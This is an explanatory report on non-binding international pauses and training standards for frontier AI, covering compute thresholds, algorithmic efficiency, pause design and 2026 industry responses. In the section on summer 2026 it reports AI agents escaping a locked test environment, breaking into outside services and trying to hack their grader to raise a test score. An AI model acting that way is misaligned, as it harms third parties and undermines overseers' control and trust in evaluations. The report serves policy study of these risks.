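# Non-binding international pauses and standards for large AI training runs: how a coalition could be built and what limits it

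## What a non-binding pause or training standard is

A non-binding international pause on AI training is a public promise by states to stop the largest training runs for a set time, with no legal duty to do so. A non-binding training standard is a similar promise to follow common rules on how companies train, test or report on large models while training continues. Some governments, campaigners and company heads favour one or the other because they think AI capabilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them, and because a binding treaty seems unlikely soon. The text could be a UN General Assembly resolution, or a joint declaration by a smaller group of states (several were issued in 2026) that others can join later. Sceptics doubt that the countries and companies that matter most would keep such a promise, given the money and military advantage at stake.

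### Training runs and the few who can carry them out

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. The developer feeds in data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model using less computing. After training, the developer builds the model into a product and deploys it to its own staff or to outside customers.

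The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit, can do about 10^15 operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A run of that size would take about 145 days on a hundred thousand H100s and four years on ten thousand. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods keep improving.

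What counts as a "large" training run also keeps changing. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the biggest known data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. By the same calculation, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

Cost keeps the number of actors small. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A newcomer has to pay for experiments as well as the final training run, which Epoch AI found made up a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

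Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power available to five top developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: OpenAI 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and the figures include chips used to serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025. Even a rich newcomer would need time to catch up, because a data centre on the largest scale takes about two years to build.

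All of these companies are American. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The frontier states, meaning those whose companies can train the most capable models, are therefore mainly the United States and China. A pause thus needs the consent of very few actors, but it fails if one of them refuses. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few companies and their home governments are able to slow AI development.

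### Pause, pacing, standard, release rule

People who want to "slow down AI" may be asking for any of four things, and a state could accept one and reject the rest.

A *pause*, or moratorium, is an agreed stop to a defined activity for a set time or until a condition is met. The best-known request is the open letter of 2023 which, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. An international version might read: "States should ensure that, for six months, no developer on their territory carries out a training run above the agreed amount of compute." (That amount is a compute threshold.)

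A non-binding limit on training compute would stop less than it seems to. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that such a limit does not halt progress, because better data and algorithms continue to improve the models below it. Recent gains have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and a text that covered only giant pre-training runs would not limit either.

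*Pacing* means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping training. The term comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A pacing standard could be worded, "States should ensure that no developer on their territory more than doubles the compute of its largest training run in any twelve months." This would substantially slow growth from a fivefold rate.

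A pause and a training standard differ partly in degree. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats a limit on the size of new training runs as a single tool that slows development when the limit is mild and stops it when the limit is severe.

A *training standard* is a common rule on how developers train, test or report on large models, and it puts no cap on size or speed. An example is "States should require developers of frontier models to admit independent evaluators during training and to publish the evaluators' findings." Proposals often combine standards with pacing. Amodei's November outline for legislation has five parts. Three are standards: risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two are speed limits and pacing. A government could adopt the three standards without asking developers to slow down.

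A *release rule* applies to the finished model, for example "States should prevent the release of any model that fails an agreed safety test." Amodei asked for something similar in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk distinguished research from release in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. A release rule suits dangers that begin when outsiders gain access to a model. It does little about a company using a model internally to build the next one, which is the first of Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down.

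### Binding and non-binding texts

International lawyers have a fairly clear test for whether an agreement binds states. A treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and whether a document is one depends on the parties' intention, not its title. Bodansky's *Legally binding versus non-legally binding instruments*, a chapter written before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, gives two practical signs of that intention. Treaties have closing clauses on ratification and entry into force, which would make no sense in a political declaration. Provisions that create a duty also tend to use "shall", while those that only state an aim tend to use "should", and treaties often contain both kinds.

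A non-binding instrument states a commitment or a request but creates no legal duty. Lawyers call such texts soft law. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) say the term includes promises that fall short of law but still "create expectations about future conduct".

Whether an agreement is legally binding is easy to confuse with how precise it is or how strongly it is enforced. Bodansky notes that a treaty can be very vague and a non-binding text quite precise, that most treaties come with little enforcement, and that states can impose sanctions for breaching a norm that is not legally binding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty on AI, but ratifying it would not by itself make anyone obey it.

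States that want a result might choose a non-binding agreement mostly because more states will join it. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate partly because its emission targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented. Bodansky thinks far fewer countries would have made pledges under the later Copenhagen Accord if the pledges had been legally binding. Guzman and Meyer add that states prefer soft law when they are unsure whether today's rule will still be a good one later, which fits a technology whose inputs grow fivefold a year. Nobody knows how much legal form changes behaviour. Bodansky writes that measuring this would require varying the legal form of an agreement while holding everything else constant.

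### How a text without legal force can change conduct

One way a non-binding promise can influence a state is through its reputation, because a state that breaks a public promise makes others less willing to trust its next one. Bodansky's example is the Helsinki declaration of 1975, an explicitly non-legal text in which the Soviet bloc and the West accepted a list of principles that included human rights. Bodansky ranks it among the most successful human rights instruments and credits its regular review conferences, which kept attention on the Soviet bloc's record and gave campaigners there something to organise around.

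Guzman and Meyer describe a case closer to AI because it involved two rivals and their weapons. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty on strategic arms, and President Reagan denied any legal duty to follow it. But he promised to keep to its limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and both sides did so for several years.

The weakness of this route is that states lose less by breaking soft law than by breaking a treaty. Guzman and Meyer argue that this is one of the reasons states choose soft law. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply even with a formal AI agreement between great powers, if nobody can enforce it. The strength of that reason depends on whether states with advanced AI will still gain from trading with other states, which Finke regards as uncertain.

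A non-binding text can also work by coordinating states that would all be content to follow the same rule and only need to know which one. Publishing a rule is then enough, because it becomes what game theorists call a focal point, and nobody gains by departing from it. Choosing a common format for reporting AI accidents or a shared method of testing models looks like this sort of problem. Coordination helps a training standard far more than it helps a pause, because a developer that keeps training during a pause pulls ahead of rivals that stop.

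The remaining route is through later law, when legislators borrow the wording of a non-binding text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records that the EU's AI Act, which is law, took its definition of an AI system from the non-binding AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich market economies. Wording can also spread quickly between non-binding texts. Roll Call (2024), a Washington newspaper, traced one chain that took eight months. It began with the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023, continued through principles and a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October and a 28-country meeting at Bletchley Park in November, and ended with a UN General Assembly resolution in March 2024. But no text in the chain limited anyone's training runs, and it is much less clear that wording that burdens its signatories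 would spread so easily.

### The bodies and blocs

The **UN General Assembly** has 193 member states with one vote each. Any member can propose a resolution at any time, but resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations. The Assembly adopted its first AI resolution without a vote in March 2024. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes the resolution's request that states "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The **Security Council** has 15 members and can make decisions that every UN member must carry out under Article 25 of the UN Charter, but five states, including the United States and China, can veto them.

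The **G7** is a group of seven rich democracies (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy). China is not a member. The **G20** includes most of the largest economies, among them both frontier states, as well as the European Union and the African Union.

States in the Assembly often negotiate and vote in blocs. The **European Union** has 27 members and can make binding law for companies that sell there. The **Group of 77** is a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, enough for a majority of the Assembly. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes how China worked with the group in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text on digital cooperation. The **African Union** has 55 members, and most Southeast Asian states belong to **ASEAN**.

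### Four conditions for success

Bodansky, following the economist Scott Barrett, makes the effectiveness of an international regime depend on how ambitious its provisions are, how many states take part and how far they comply. Those three carry over to AI, where the speed of the technology adds a fourth:

1. The text asks for something that matters.
2. Enough states sign it.
3. The frontier states and their companies comply.
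4. All this happens in time.

The first two tend to conflict, since a text that asks for little is easier to sign. "Enough" also depends on which states sign, as well as how many. A resolution with 150 votes and neither frontier state behind it could still make refusing harder, but it would not cover the companies that carry out the largest runs. Compliance also takes a step that a ban on nuclear tests, for example, does not, because governments sign the text but private companies do the training. A government that means to keep its word has to adopt domestic rules, or at least press its companies to comply.

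Soft (non-binding) law on AI has developed far faster than hard law, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), but it may still be too slow. The UN's new scientific panel and its global dialogue on AI come up for review only in 2027 or 2028, as Stokel-Walker reports, and states could not give them a stronger mandate before then. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate, a text that takes two years to negotiate will apply to runs 25 times larger than those at the start of the talks.

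## Deciding what the text should ask for

Whoever drafts a pause has to decide which activity stops, above what threshold, for how long, with what exemptions, and on what condition the pause ends. A training standard needs most of the same decisions, but a badly chosen number does less damage in a standard because training continues either way.

### The activity

A sound definition of a training run counts every operation that contributed to the finished weights. Covering only pre-training is simplest, but a developer could then shift computing into post-training, or train one model in several stages that each stay below the limit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, comes close to the fuller count by adding the computing used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

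A count of this kind still leaves out experiments, which use more computing than final runs at the developers that Epoch AI has studied. The computing capacity available for experiments is growing quickly. In December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run would permit all of those runs.

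To close this gap, a drafter could limit computing capacity, measured in operations per second, instead of the total operations in one run. Regulatory proposals often set the threshold at 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of linked chips, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Outsiders can see capacity before a run begins. But the same chips also run AI models for customers, so the limit would restrict ordinary use of AI as well.

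The widest option covers research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combines all the options. It would limit training, allow groups of more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) only in monitored facilities, and restrict research into algorithms that lead towards superintelligence. The research limits would slow algorithmic progress, which a compute cap doesn't restrict. But they would require governments to tell scientists what they may not study, and few governments are likely to promise that in a resolution.

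### Compute thresholds

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add that compute is an objective measure, while tests of a model's abilities miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The paper argues for a pause, and one of its authors belongs to the campaign group PauseAI.

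The "button" is a standing ability to stop training above a threshold. It would combine controls inside chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and laws on who may make, buy and use them. The quickest chip control to introduce is a firmware update that makes a chip stop or slow down after a set number of operations until an authority renews its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think this could be done within a year, though a well-funded developer might tamper with it. Tamper-proof versions need several years of research.

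Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but none limits the size of a run. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. So did President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

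A compute threshold needs a disclosure rule. When developers publish too little for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's performance, such as its benchmark scores. The largest run Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones. Undisclosed runs may be larger.

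A low threshold covers many more developers, including ones that are hard to count. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various thresholds, but warns that the full number of models above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Its ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which anyone can already download.

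### How a fixed cap loses its effect

Suppose the text caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. At an H100's 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run at the cap takes about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing it in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips, which would have cost roughly $900 million at the 2025 price implied by MIRI's figures.

As Finke points out, a fixed cap does not stop progress, because it limits only the number of operations in a training run while methods can keep getting more efficient. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer needs only a third of the compute to match last year's model. After two years, a run at the 10^26 FLOP cap would be equivalent to 10^26 × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the old efficiency, nearly twice the size of Grok 4's run. To keep capability from rising over those two years, the cap would have to fall to 10^26 ÷ 9, or about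 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and published estimates vary a great deal:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, from a study published in 2024.
- *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, against 22,000-fold in earlier work. Those totals come to about 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold a year.
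- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct check, which looks for newer models that match older ones with less compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. There were few cases, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

The table shows how each rate affects a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives the time until a run at the cap can achieve as much as a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would have achieved at the starting date's efficiency.

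| Efficiency gain per year | Worth of a capped run after two years | Cap that would hold capability level | Time to reach Grok 4's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 28 months |
| 3× | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 18 months |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 11 months |
| 10× | 1 × 10^28 | 1 × 10^24 | 8 months |

The best evidence from 2026 points to the lower half of this table. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.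 According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026), METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but called that number uncertain too.

For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of the product of compute and efficiency, and that compute used to grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, for a combined factor of 15. Doubling the pace of capability growth would require a factor of 15 × 15 = 225. If compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency has to grow 45-fold. Even a pace 1.3 times as fast, METR's low figure, implies that efficiency grows nearly sevenfold a year.

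These numbers are rough, because they rest on one company and a simple model of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two caveats from METR. The index behind METR's estimate measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Still, sixfold a year now looks like a better working assumption than threefold. At that rate, a cap meant to keep capability constant would have to fall within two years from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

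Gains may be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that improvements in method help more at larger scales, and that for runs of only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade could be as little as 20-fold. Developers held to a fixed size might therefore miss improvements that work best in larger runs. The same paper attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, which today's language models use. Another such change could very quickly make a cap far too loose, even if the cap were scheduled to fall by the same factor each year.

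Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise the cap regularly. The panel would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the cap whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous best. Similarly, the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a new law. An international text would have to name a body to make these revisions, or states would have to renegotiate the number each time. Judging by the table, even a year between revisions seems long.

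### Capability thresholds and AI research by AI

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do. Finke's examples include a model that can copy itself without help, carry out cyberattacks at a given level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such a threshold would not go out of date as methods improve, because it addresses the danger directly. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer might learn only during or after a training run that the model had crossed the threshold. Finke adds that nobody has yet defined capability levels well enough to stop developers from evading them.

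Many people worry most about AI that speeds up the building of better AI, so a drafter could make that the trigger for a pause. The text could say, "States should ensure that developers stop new training runs once AI has doubled their rate of progress." This would cover experiments and internal use, which a compute threshold misses. But the speedup is very hard to measure, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. The evaluators needed data on unreleased models and, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, about 15 interviews with key staff. They still could not tell whether the acceleration was nearer 1.3 or 3 times, so they could not have clearly said whether Anthropic had crossed the proposed threshold.

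The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Infobae reports that Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7 times. METR's comparable figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not released. Staff surveys gave far higher numbers, with some employees estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these as very weak evidence.

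Companies' own thresholds have run into the same problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two rival governments will surely disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed if even a company and an evaluator with access to its private data can.

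These weaknesses are a reason to use the measures together. Compute is known in advance, so it can determine which developers have to submit to tests, and the test results can determine what happens next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes this for American law. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

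### Duration

A short fixed term, such as the six months in the 2023 open letter, is easy to agree on and easy to check. Its effect depends on what developers are allowed to do in the meantime. If chip purchases and research continue at recent rates, after six months the largest feasible run will be about 2.2 times as large and training methods about 1.7 times as efficient (assuming efficiency triples each year). The first run after the pause could then have almost four times the effective compute of the last one before it. Such a pause mostly provides time for safety work and negotiation.

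The public might not notice much change at first, because models finished before the pause would keep appearing for a few months. When Epoch AI estimates what companies spend on research, it assumes that the computing for a model takes place about a quarter before its release.

A longer pause allows more safety research but also gives developers outside the pause more time to catch up. The MIRI paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. On those figures, a pause of more than about two years would require almost every country with serious computing power to join. The MIRI draft aims for this because the halt it proposes could last for decades.

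Finke sees two problems with any fixed end date. Developers who expect the pause to lapse can use it to prepare for a burst of training, and everyone who wants to influence the renewal knows exactly when to lobby. A text could reduce the first problem by also limiting preparations, such as new data centres, but that would be harder to enforce.

### Exemptions

Both Finke and the MIRI draft leave existing models in use. This protects the businesses and public services that depend on them, and it makes a pause much easier to accept for states that have no frontier developers and only want to use AI. But developers would also keep their AI research assistants. METR heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously, so a pause on large training runs alone would leave most of that help in place.

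There is a good case for exempting safety research, because some experiments need a powerful model. But a developer could label ordinary work as safety research. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a partial answer called model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could train and test the model but could not release it without a key from a third party. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that this would not prevent misuse by the developer itself. The chips would also take one to five years to develop.

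Military exemptions are common in AI law. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The same exclusion would make a pause easier for large powers to sign, but a government could then avoid the pause by placing a training run under its defence ministry, since frontier models are useful for both civilian and military work.

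### The condition for ending

Finke's July 2026 paper is mainly about when such an agreement should be relaxed or ended. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties it examines contains a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a state may leave. Finke judges seven possible conditions for relaxing or ending an agreement by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they track the real risk, how much sovereignty they preserve, how easily states could verify them, and whether they have a good precedent.

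| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Ease of verifying | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful AI incidents for a time | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint AI project for the whole world | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
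| A condition that a new body specifies later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI's effects. It is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but one of Finke's examples shows how hard preparedness would be to judge. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. States that had made the first result their condition for lifting the pause would have lifted it too early.

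A condition that ties the end of the pause to incidents looks easier to apply, since databases already track them. One that Finke cites recorded 370 in 2025. But someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause incidents on purpose. A period with few incidents under restrictions would also give little evidence of what might happen without the restrictions.

Finke recommends stopping first and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave earlier by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

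This design is for an agreement between NATO members and China, but much of it would suit a non-binding text. States that disagree about what would make AI safe could still agree to pause while they work it out. A withdrawal clause matters less when any state can leave without breaking the law, though four months' warning would still help the others. The parties may never agree on a condition, and the plan would then become a fixed limit of five or seven years, with the faults Finke finds in fixed limits.

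### What a training standard could require

A standard avoids most of these problems because it does not have to define when training may resume. It could ask governments to obtain four things from developers.

The text could ask for notice before large training runs, with wording such as "States should ensure that developers notify a national authority 30 days before starting any training run above 10^26 FLOP." The EU AI Act already requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's threshold, or of learning that they will cross it. Giving notice takes a developer very little work, and a government that later wanted a pause would at least know which runs to stop.

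*Tests during the run.* Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, and evaluators could test these for the four dangers on Amodei's list. In Amodei's plan, the evaluators could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Testing before the run ends matters most for models that a company intends to use internally. A stronger text would also state what result should stop the run, making that part of the standard a conditional pause.

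The text could ask companies to secure their models' weights, because anyone who steals them gets the result of the training run without needing the chips. Amodei would require strong security standards and regular tests in which friendly experts try to break in. Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their weights, so they should comply with this request better than with others.

*Incident reports.* Developers would promptly report serious events in the same four areas, preferably in a common format so that governments could compare them.

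A text like this should attract more signatures than a pause, mainly because it requires less of the states that matter most. A frontier state that signs keeps its lead. If a rival breaks the promise, the state that complied has lost some time to testing, but not a whole generation of models. EU members already apply similar rules to their own market and could sign without passing new laws. There is also some industry support. Anthropic backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Amodei has promised substantial funding for a proposal on model testing.

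The same features make a standard a weak restraint. A developer could meet all four requirements and still train the largest model it could afford, as fast as it could. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and gave METR unusual access to its data, yet METR found it moving at twice its earlier pace. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. A standard that required full publication could therefore speed up the developers it was meant to make safer, so its drafters would probably have to let developers share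 some findings with evaluators and governments in confidence.

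## Campaigns for a pause and how companies answered

Campaigners first asked AI companies to pause training. When the companies continued, later campaigns turned to governments. In 2026, some of the companies began asking governments to help them slow down.

### The open letters and PauseAI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in large AI training runs. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company four months later. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies didn't quickly agree to pause.

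*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused. Felstead thinks the labs didn't pause because none could be confident the others would follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim about OpenAI's plans rather than agreeing to the request.

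In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading companies, including Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, signed the statement, which didn't commit them to anything.

The 2025 campaigns targeted governments. In September, the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including a few employees of frontier companies, asked states to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that nobody should allow. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that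 it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but no chief executive of a frontier developer did. Neither text specifies which training runs would have to stop, which probably made both easier to sign.

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general models until developers can show that those models are safe. Its protests have been small. It held the first outside a Microsoft office in Brussels in May 2023, and a year later its members demonstrated in about a dozen countries before an AI summit in Seoul. Its best-known protest, outside Google DeepMind's London offices in June 2025, was about Google's delay in publishing a safety report for a model it had already released. Sixty British parliamentarians signed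 a letter making the same complaint that August. PauseAI therefore found its most powerful allies when it asked a company to keep a promise about disclosure, which belongs in a training standard rather than a pause.

### The summer of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It also said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. That is close to a conditional commitment, a promise that takes effect only when others make it too, although "expect" does not oblige the company to act. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone.

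On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and these were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, as victims. Fortune (2026) later reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services. Amodei wrote that the agents had acted as a swarm, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the software grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

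A week later, employees of the frontier companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi reports 1,224 signatories and notes that they wanted mechanisms for the future, not a change of pace now. Willison later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

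In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities.

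OpenAI did not mention any campaign, but pressure from staff may have mattered. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. That same week, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

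The interruption was short. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, trained in its largest run yet on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The larger reinforcement-learning run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September.

### Amodei's September essay

Two Anthropic employees resigned around the start of September. Jon Benton said AI companies were underinvesting in safety, and Jacob Coxon, a scientist, warned that they were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control" (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Coxon's warning drew wide attention. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

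He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each company admits outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
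2. Companies in democratic countries, with their governments' support, agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

A non-binding international text would belong mainly to the third step, which Amodei left vaguest.

His rivals replied within two days, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right", and again shared his own proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work, and he linked the essay to his proposal for an industry-wide standards body. None of them named a training run he would stop or a maximum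 rate of progress he would keep to.

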